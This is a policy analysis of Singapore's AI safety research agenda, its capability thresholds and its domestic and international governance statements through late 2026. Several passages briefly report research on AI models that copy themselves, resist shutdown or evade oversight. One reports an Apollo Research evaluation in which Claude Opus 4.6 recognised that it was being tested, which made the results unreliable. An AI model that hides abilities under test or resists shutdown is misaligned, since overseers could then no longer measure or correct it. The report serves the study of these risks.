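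Even a perfect study would not show why the threshold should be 10 points instead of 5 or 20. That depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how much harm a successful one would do, and how much risk the public is willing to accept in return for the model's benefits. Researchers can try to estimate the first two, but only roughly. The last is a political decision, and research on policy is outside the scope of both reports. Research under the agenda can therefore produce better tools for applying a threshold that somebody else has to choose.

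The 2026 report calls for "clear, operationalizable red lines" for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. A red line is operationalisable if a test can show whether a model has crossed it. The summary refers readers to the chapter on loss-of-control risk for details, but that chapter neither proposes red lines nor explains how to draw them.

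The chapter does describe the measurements that a red line would need. Researchers have begun to test whether models can copy themselves to other machines, resist shutdown or improve the software around them. Bengio and colleagues stress that the results depend on the model, its tools, the environment, the task and the budget. A usable red line might therefore be that a model with a stated budget and set of tools must not succeed in more than 1% of attempts to copy itself to a new machine and keep running for a week without help. Bengio and colleagues regard the existing results as early evidence about separate abilities and do not claim that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

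Such a test also has to work on a model that may recognise it. The 2026 report describes an evaluation by Apollo Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 often remarked that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. If a model can hide an ability during a test, a result below the red line is weak evidence that the model is really below it. The report therefore prioritises tests that a model cannot distinguish from real use, and giving outside testers enough access to detect when a model recognises a test.

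The report lists "agreed risk thresholds" first among the needs common to every policy area, but does not say who should agree on them. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues observe that some companies revised their safety frameworks when models crossed earlier thresholds. They do not discuss whether this was a sensible correction or a way to avoid the consequences, although Anthropic's experience shows how much the difference matters. They also suggest tools to alert outside authorities when a company's internal use of AI meets a legal threshold, though Singapore has no such threshold.

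### Research and accountability

The 2026 report argues that research alone will not solve these problems. It says that many recent incidents were preventable with existing methods, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. Its clearest example is sexual images made without consent. The science of preventing them is comparatively mature, and the main challenges are establishing common standards, securing adoption, and building safeguards that users cannot easily remove. The report concludes that researchers had known for years how to prevent some of the past year's prominent incidents, but market incentives were too weak to make companies do so.

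This weakens the case for waiting until the science is ready before imposing any duties. Immature science is a good reason to delay setting a precise limit on biological uplift, which nobody can yet measure well, but not to delay requiring developers to use safeguards that already work or to report what they know. Bengio and colleagues ask policymakers to establish reporting by frontier developers because researchers need the evidence, so some of the research on the agenda depends on policy coming first.

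The Singapore Consensus stops short of recommending a law and describes itself as a scientific consensus, not a policy document. Tegmark had gone further in 2025, when he hoped governments would soon treat AI like biotechnology, where new drugs have to pass trials before companies can sell them.

### How much agreement there was

SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the conference organisers' page on the 2025 report, states that the document "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus". The organisers were thus looking for agreement from the start, and the process suited that aim. A small committee chose the topics for the first draft, and the writers then looked for points that most participants could support. Neither report records a vote or lists the objections, so readers cannot tell how close any item came to being dropped.

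The contributors also disagree about the risks themselves. The 2025 report acknowledges that some experts consider a loss of control within the next several years implausible, while others think it likely. This disagreement need not undermine the agenda, because researchers on both sides can want a good test of whether models can evade oversight. The result would help show who is right.

Disagreement about priorities is more serious for a document with "priorities" in its title. Bengio and colleagues report a high level of agreement on priorities but concede that not all contributors agree on how to rank the research objectives. Funders need a ranking more than a list because they have to choose between, for example, tests of hacking ability and studies of how models work internally. The 2026 report helps somewhat by naming the most urgent problems in each of seven policy areas, such as cyber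 misuse and child safety, but it does not rank the areas.

The Singapore Consensus acknowledges other limits. It is written in English, and its contributors came from only some parts of the world. Billions of people who do not use generative AI, or even the internet, had no part in it. The participants also have interests of their own. Three testing firms that the AI Verify Foundation accredited in October 2026 (AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering and Vulcan) contributed to the report, which has a new paragraph on the value of independent testing providers. The paragraph is reasonable, and many people with no commercial interest in testing would agree with it, but a consensus among people who work on AI safety will tend to favour more of that work.

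Unlike the Paris summit, the process still got researchers from competing American and Chinese organisations to put their names to one technical document that plainly discusses catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua University dean who served on both committees, called the first report a promising sign "in an era of geopolitical fragmentation", Davies reported. The narrow scope probably made agreement easier, because the participants did not have to agree on who should regulate AI or how.

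### Effects on policy and research

IMDA has promoted the agenda abroad. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article for the OECD, IMDA representatives present it as a research roadmap and a common language for cooperation, including among South-East Asian countries. Their summary of risk assessment closely follows the 2025 report but omits the reference to thresholds, shortening whether risks "cross thresholds that demand specific action" to whether they "demand specific action". They may have made the cut just to save space, but thresholds were evidently not what they most wanted to bring to governments' attention.

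By autumn 2026 Singapore's leaders were making proposals much like the areas of mutual interest. On 24 September Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state, said countries should agree on when extra safeguards start, especially once a system crosses an important capability threshold, according to The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026). Three days later, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the United Nations that scientific cooperation and comparable testing could be a starting point even where governments disagree about regulation, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*.

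In an online meeting with other leaders on 28 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made the most practical of these proposals, a small pilot in which willing countries and organisations would report AI incidents to one another. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, the first steps are to agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. The pilot would include near misses, which existing reporting rules may not cover. Like the Consensus, Wong drew a comparison with aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents.

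The agenda may have influenced these proposals, since officials from Tan's ministry contributed to both reports. But incident reporting and the comparison with aviation are common ideas in AI safety, and the summer's attacks by AI agents gave governments enough reason to take them up. The proposals show that Singapore's leaders now want governments to agree on some matters that the 2025 report left to research.

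There is less evidence of an effect on research. Singapore AISI's test with South Korea addressed several problems on the list, such as how to build realistic environments for testing agents. However, the international network published results from its first joint exercise in February 2025, before the Consensus existed. The 2026 report calls for safety benchmarks in many languages, but Singapore AISI was already working on these, so that work may have shaped the agenda.

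Funding would be a clearer sign. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) welcomed "offers of funding" for research projects prioritised through the Consensus and hoped they would turn dialogue into action. She did not name a funder, an amount or a project, and there is no public sign yet of a funding call tied to the agenda. The offers may still lead to grants, which take time to arrange. A joint project in which American and Chinese laboratories tested the same model against the same proposed threshold would be stronger evidence, because it would show that rivals were willing to act on the mutual interest the reports describe.

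## Whether Singapore adopted capability thresholds and if-then commitments

Singapore's domestic guidance contains no capability thresholds, although the country's leaders have twice endorsed international texts that call for them. In the autumn of 2026, ministers began to speak in favour of thresholds and stricter safeguards, but by mid-November they had not announced any rule that depends on what a model can do.

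### The five elements in Singapore's own instruments

The table shows whether each Singapore instrument includes each of the five elements of a developer's safety framework. Only abilities that could lead to severe harm count as dangerous capabilities, so a chatbot's tendency to make up facts does not count.

| Instrument | Dangerous capability | Threshold | Test | Action | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
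| Generative AI framework, 2024 | Two, as examples for research | Left to policymakers | Too few exist, by its own account | More oversight, unspecified | Policymakers, unspecified |
| AI Verify | None | None | Fairness, explainability, robustness | None | Nobody |
| Moonshot and the Starter Kit for applications | None; harmful answers instead | Each organisation's own; zero failures on the gravest content | Benchmarks and red teaming | Fix and retest | Deployer |
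| Assurance sandbox and tester accreditation | None | None | Whatever deployer and tester agree | None | Nobody |
| Singapore AISI's published tests | None in the tests it led | None | Safeguards across languages; agents' conduct | None | Nobody |
| Agents framework and testing kit, 2026 | None | Depends on the action, such as a payment above a chosen amount | Trials before launch, then monitoring | Wait for a person's approval | A named person at the deployer |
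| Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 | Many | Called for, but none set | Research on better ones | Proposals only | Nobody |

No instrument has all five elements, though the Starter Kit and the agents framework come closest in form. The kit's zero-failure rule for the most serious content and a shop's rule that an employee must approve large refunds each have a level, a test, an action and someone to take it. But a bad answer or a risky payment triggers these rules, regardless of the underlying model's capabilities.

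The Singapore Consensus names the dangerous capabilities that those rules leave out, but it does not make anyone responsible for setting thresholds for them. IMDA wrote the advice for deployers and helped write the Consensus. Each contains part of a capability-based rule, but IMDA has not yet combined the parts in one document.

IMDA has also made no commitments itself. It only advises others to make rules, so a company that ignores the advice breaks no promise. Singapore's general guidance therefore contains neither capability thresholds nor if-then commitments in the developers' sense, although it recommends that businesses adopt rules with a similar structure.

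### The Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024

Singapore endorsed the idea of thresholds abroad before it published most of these instruments. At the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The statement's opening list of countries includes Singapore, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists it as a signatory. Companies signed a separate document at the summit, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

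The ministers acknowledged that governments have a role in identifying thresholds at which the risks from frontier models "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". This wording concerns the risk before safeguards. If a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen but a filter blocked all such questions, the model would still be over the threshold, and the filter would be the mitigation that made the model acceptable.

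They named two kinds of capability that could create such risks. One is meaningfully helping non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The other is evading human oversight, for instance by bypassing safeguards, deceiving people or replicating without permission. The 2024 framework, which IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation released eight days later, does not mention help with such weapons and treats autonomous replication only as a research topic.

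The Seoul statement gives as little detail on the other elements as Singapore's domestic guidance does. It sets no level and specifies no test, and the only action it includes is unspecified mitigation. The ministers affirmed developers' "particular responsibility" for the safety of their systems but did not say what a government would do if a developer neglected it.

The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds and define the dangerous capabilities, with the "ambition" of developing proposals before the AI Action Summit in France in February 2025. Around that summit Singapore presented two other projects, the pilot that paired deployers with testing firms and the test of chatbots in ten languages, but neither contained a threshold. Both fit other parts of the Seoul text, in which the ministers planned to cooperate on safety testing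 and recognised the need for methods that take account of different cultures and languages. The day before the ministers issued that text, Singapore, nine other countries and the European Union had also backed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

The plan for thresholds was joint, so Singapore is not solely responsible for carrying it out. But its own contributions in Paris concerned how to test AI and did not address what should happen after a bad result.

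### The call of September 2026

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong signed the second international text. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) came out on 21 September with the names of 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, initiated it after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real computer systems. The leaders make three requests:

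1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

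The third request is structured as an if-then commitment in which the action is a meeting. If a model could attack power grids by itself, states would meet to discuss it, and the developer could keep offering the model in the meantime. The meeting could lead to something stronger, but the leaders name no capability or threshold, and they do not say who would determine that a model had crossed one. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call binds nobody, creates no UN agency and leaves the details for governments to negotiate. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed at the launch, so the governments with the most direct power over the leading developers had not joined.

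The first request is harder to reconcile with Singapore's policy at home. Wong endorsed "mandatory" testing and "sufficient access" for evaluators. Fifteen days later Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, told Parliament that Singapore does not require developers to give it access to their models. The two positions are compatible on a narrow reading, because the call is for companies to act, not for each government to pass a law, and the evaluators could work for another country's institute. Teo mentioned the call in the same reply, so she evidently saw no conflict. But if no government makes the testing mandatory, companies can still decide how much to do.

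### How ministers' statements changed

In May 2025 Teo said that a "blunderbuss approach" to regulating AI would not serve Singapore well and that the authorities should first look at specific risks from specific uses, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo unveils enhanced Singapore AI language model*. She thought targeted measures were needed for AI-generated content that sways voters but not for harmless entertainment. She said it was "a little too early to say" whether Singapore would one day need broader legislation.

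By 2026 the government had said in an update of its national AI strategy that it would "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". Alex Yeo, a member of Parliament, quoted the phrase in a question to MDDI (2026). In September Teo compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations cover everything from building an aircraft to running an airport. "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," she wrote, according to The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*. She gave no date and added that the safeguards for advanced AI still needed research and testing.

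A week later, on 24 September, Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state in her ministry, came close to describing a complete if-then rule at a forum on business with China. The Straits Times reported that he wanted countries to measure more consistently whether models can assist in advanced cyber operations or biological research, or act on their own. He said additional safeguards should start when an evaluation shows that a system has crossed an important capability threshold. His examples included controlling access to the dangerous capability, limiting the tools a model can reach, monitoring it, and making sure operators can intervene.

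Tan's proposal includes named capabilities, a test and a list of actions, but it doesn't set a threshold level or identify who would have to respond. He was describing what countries should agree on with each other, and he announced nothing for Singapore itself. He also stressed that countries need not all regulate AI in the same way.

In her written reply of 6 October, Teo said Singapore's government was studying stronger safeguards for essential services and other high-risk uses. These could include more rigorous testing, independently verifiable evidence that safeguards work, tighter controls on deployment and stronger regulatory oversight. The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* reports that the limits she describes depend on the sensitivity of the data and systems, the AI system's autonomy, and how severe and reparable the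 harm could be. She said, "The greater the potential harm, the stronger the safeguards should be."

This is a sliding scale, not a threshold. Teo had applied a similar principle to regulated sectors a year earlier, saying that "the higher the autonomy, the stronger the assurance needed" (Computer Weekly, *Singapore unveils efforts to govern agentic AI, prepare for post-quantum era*, 2025). A scale can cover a hospital and a hotel with one principle, and it avoids the incentive that a costly threshold gives companies to stay just below it. Its weakness is that a bank and its regulator can agree that an agent needs "stronger" safeguards and still disagree about whether it needs one more test or ten. A threshold settles at least part of that disagreement before anyone has money at stake.

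CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing* reports that, a week after Teo's reply, K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, compared the most capable tools with powerful weapons. He asked whether a government would make such tools broadly available or "put a framework around it as to who can access it". OpenAI chose this kind of control for Astra's advanced cyber abilities. Shanmugam did not propose a capability level at which access control should start, or say which government should impose it.

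Part of the official position has barely changed, despite the change in tone. In October 2025 Andre Low, another MP, asked for a specific plan to regulate the high-risk capabilities of AI agents and asked whether it would include new legal powers. MDDI (2025) replied that many of the risks were extensions of existing challenges, that existing rules applied, and that it was reviewing how to adapt its frameworks to agents' increased autonomy. Tan repeated this answer to Parliament almost word for word on 7 October 2026. In between, IMDA had issued and revised its agents framework, so the review had produced a framework but nothing binding.

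### The response to Mythos

The government's handling of Claude Mythos in May 2026 shows how Singapore responds to a dangerous capability when it has no threshold for it. Mythos could find and exploit software flaws by itself, and Anthropic had released it only to a limited group of partners. MDDI (2026) told Parliament on 5 May that the government had no access to the model and could not test it. The government relied on published evaluations, threat intelligence, and its contacts with the major AI laboratories and with partners that had access.

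The same day, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) was to write to the boards of all owners of critical information infrastructure, the computer systems that essential services depend on. The letter set out what CSA expected of them, including a review of their cyber risks in light of AI-enabled threats. CSA was also reviewing the owners' obligations. Under the Cybersecurity Act, it can direct owners to act and enforce those directions. MDDI said the problem was broader than any single model.

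This response had most of the five elements. The capability was autonomous hacking, the evidence came from other people's evaluations, the action was a review of defences, and a public agency with legal powers was in charge. The missing element was a level fixed beforehand. Saktiandi Supaat, an MP, had asked what "early-warning indicators or triggers" the government was developing. MDDI replied that it was staying in touch with technology companies, watching which flaws attackers exploit, and monitoring exposed systems, but none of these activities specifies a result that obliges someone to act.

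MDDI regarded Mythos as part of a continuum rather than a turning point, because the more widely available GPT-5.5 already had comparable abilities and open models were likely to follow within months. This is a fair argument against a rule about one famous model, but a weaker one against thresholds in general, because a government can set a limit on a continuum, as it does with speed limits. With a threshold in place, infrastructure owners might have known in 2025 what they would have to do once models could hack at a stated level, and could have budgeted for it.

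### Four ways to read the record

Singapore's testing is not a substitute for capability thresholds, because the tests in AI Verify, Moonshot and the assurance sandbox do not measure dangerous capabilities. Officials do not claim that they do. Almost every row in the table has a test, but no row has a level of dangerous capability. Tan said in September that evaluations help people understand what a model can do, while guard rails determine what it may do. Most of Singapore's effort has gone into testing, but the government has not argued that testing makes thresholds unnecessary.

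Official statements give more support to the view that testing comes first because thresholds need sound measurement. When Cai Yinzhou, an MP, asked in February 2026 about compulsory content filters and audits of AI models, MDDI (2026) began its answer by saying that testing standards and technical solutions "are still developing". In July, *Learning through usage, Singapore seeks AI, quantum computing edge* (Chng, 2026) reported that Teo expected it to take "quite a long time" before anyone understands the range of problems that agents could cause. *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach*, in The Straits Times, reported that on 2 October she described testing as a source of evidence on "the limits to set for AI systems, regardless of how they are deployed". That last clause departs from her 2025 position, in which everything depended on how AI was used.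 Singapore AISI's results also support caution, since the best model in its test with South Korea did much better in one laboratory than in the other.

Two facts count against this reading. A government building up to capability thresholds would need tests of whether models can hack or help with weapons, and Singapore AISI has published no such tests that it led. No official has said how good measurement would have to be before a threshold could follow, so the measurement stage could last indefinitely. A government could also set a provisional threshold using the levels that developers already assign to their own models.

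A third possibility is that Singapore leaves thresholds to the companies and states that build frontier models, and in practice it mostly does. Tan told Parliament in October that frontier companies were welcome to take greater responsibility, for example by identifying new capabilities early and putting safeguards in place before wide release. The US government has its own threshold. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a 2026 executive order under which the US government gets a voluntary preview of "covered models" before anyone else. The threshold that determines which models are covered is classified, so Singapore cannot plan around it.

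But ministers do not seem content with Singapore's present reliance on others to set thresholds. According to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*, Teo called the developers' safeguards "important, but insufficient" on 2 October, chiefly because malicious users can turn to open models. By signing the September call, Wong also asked for an institution in which states without large developers would have a voice.

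On the best reading of the documents, Singapore supports thresholds internationally but has not adopted them at home. The Seoul statement, the September call and Tan's speech all concern what governments should work out together. Teo's October reply makes the same division. At home, limits on AI depend on how an organisation deploys it. For "catastrophic or even extinction-level" risks, which the government neither dismisses nor assumes will happen, Teo said Singapore would watch the evidence, build technical capabilities and work internationally on measures as the evidence develops, CNA reported.

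A country can consistently want a treaty on a subject and decline to legislate alone, as many do on taxes or emissions. The 2024 framework doesn't quite fit this pattern, because its passage on thresholds appears in domestic guidance, but nobody has acted on that passage. The pattern also doesn't explain why Singapore acts this way. The reason officials have given most often is the need for better measurement, but they were usually talking about safeguards or standards in general, not about thresholds.

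### Explanations from officials and from inference

The simplest explanation for Singapore's lack of thresholds is that few or no frontier developers are under its jurisdiction. Singapore's public research agency A*STAR built MERaLiON, a language model that handles Malay, Tamil, Thai and the local mixture of languages, but it serves regional needs and does not compete with Astra or Claude. He Ruimin, the government's chief AI officer, said in September that international collaboration was necessary because only a few countries develop many of the models. Applying his point to Singapore's lack of thresholds is an inference, though a natural one.

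The absence of frontier developers in Singapore is only a partial explanation. In Seoul the ministers recognised a role in evaluating models "developed in our jurisdictions", which hardly concerns Singapore. But they also recognised a role in setting up frameworks for the deployment and use of commercially or publicly available frontier models in their jurisdictions, and Singaporean companies use such models every day. A capability threshold can also bind organisations other than the developer. For example, CSA could require the owners of power stations and banks' core systems to repair known flaws within a shorter period when a developer rates a new model High or Critical for cybersecurity. Singapore has no such rule, although it would have all five elements and would apply only to organisations that CSA already supervises.

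Singapore's economy mostly deploys AI rather than developing it, and this explains more. Tan said the country should become "exceptionally good" at turning AI capability into economic and social value instead of trying to accumulate capability. When Kenneth Tiong, an MP, asked in July about a US order barring foreigners from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, MDDI (2026) replied that only a small proportion of demand is for uses that need frontier models, and that capable models are already available for most other uses. A ministry with this view would naturally write guidance first for businesses such as a bank with a chatbot or a shop with a refund agent, though this is also an inference, because MDDI was answering a question about supply. The focus on deployment explains what Singapore's guidance covers better than what it omits, since a well-run bank's customers can still lose money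 to an attacker who uses a more capable model.

Officials have spoken most openly about their dependence on companies' goodwill. Teo said a rigid requirement for access could lead companies to share less. Shanmugam said in October that countries depend on the big technology companies, and that he had asked the companies for "full transparency immediately" when something goes wrong. He said they responded cooperatively, and talks continued.

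Commercial interests may also help explain why Singapore has no thresholds. The newest statements come from mid-November, when the United States announced that companies in Singapore and four other countries would need licences for advanced AI chips. Teo said Singapore would seek "trusted access" for legitimate businesses, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. The Straits Times' *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* reported that she also welcomed the activities OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had set up in Singapore and wanted to help them "expand their footprint". A government in that position has reasons not to be the first to impose a burdensome rule on these companies. No minister has given this explanation, and the companies might not object to every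 rule. CNA noted in its account of Shanmugam's remarks that OpenAI and Anthropic had both spoken to Australian legislators in favour of a legal duty to report breaches by their agents.

A general dislike of binding rules is not a convincing explanation, because Singapore has passed laws on online advertising in elections and on workplace fairness. *Singapore Business Updates* (2026), a November bulletin from the law firm Withers, describes a new Digital Infrastructure Bill that would license major cloud providers and data centres. Those facilities are in Singapore, and their failure would stop services there. The government appears more willing to legislate where it can see the harm and reach the company responsible.

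### The criticism of voluntary guidance

Much of the public pressure on the voluntary approach has come from questions by MPs, several of whom asked, in effect, for a threshold at which requirements would become binding. In May 2026 Sylvia Lim asked what triggers would turn the agents framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) named no triggers and replied that uses and safeguards were still evolving and that it would monitor, consult and adjust the framework. In August Cai asked whether the ministry would make requirements mandatory where the consequences could be serious, and MDDI (2026) referred him to the answer it had given Yeo in July. The factors in that answer, as MDDI later restated them, included how an organisation deploys the technology, what harms may arise and how well existing measures work.

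Those factors are sensible, but they do not show when the government will act. A hospital group deciding whether to pay for outside testing cannot work out from them whether the testing will become compulsory next year or never. Nor can critics show that the government has waited too long, because it has not said what would lead it to act. This is the strongest objection to the present approach, and it holds even if legislation would be premature today, because the government could publish the conditions for a future rule without yet passing one.

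The government's best reply is that fixed triggers become outdated. As Anthropic's models approached some of its thresholds, its tests could not determine whether the models had crossed them, and it had to replace those thresholds. OpenAI was rewriting its framework while it decided what to do about Astra. A regulator that keeps its discretion can respond to a danger nobody had listed, as CSA did with its letter in May. Discretion works less well when the response is expensive or unpopular, because the regulator can always find a reason to study the matter further.

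MDDI also points out that organisations are still bound by existing laws. In its 2025 reply to Low, it listed the statutes on personal data, workplace fairness and broadcasting, along with sector guidelines for healthcare, finance and law. The international law firm Mayer Brown found in *AI Regulation In Singapore And Hong Kong* (2026) that Singapore still relied on existing laws and voluntary frameworks but had put sharper emphasis on practical controls. These laws deal well with a leaked customer file or a biased dismissal, but less well with a frontier model, because the developer may be abroad and the person who misuses the model may have no connection with any business in Singapore.

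Cai raised a different gap in May, when he asked MDDI (2026) whether the government was considering strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not careless. A language model's output is partly random, so some risk remains after a company has taken every reasonable precaution. Strict liability would give companies a reason to reduce risks that no regulator had thought to list. It is of little use against a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed what any company can pay. This is one reason developers' frameworks concentrate on prevention.

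Teo said in October that further measures were under study, and these would answer some of the criticism if they became binding. An operator of an essential service might then have to provide independent evidence that its safeguards work before using an AI agent. A report from one of the accredited testing firms could serve as that evidence. Under Teo's criteria, the duty would depend on the operator's data, the agent's autonomy and the possible harm. A developer's release of a model with much greater hacking ability would not trigger the duty unless the operator changed how it used AI.
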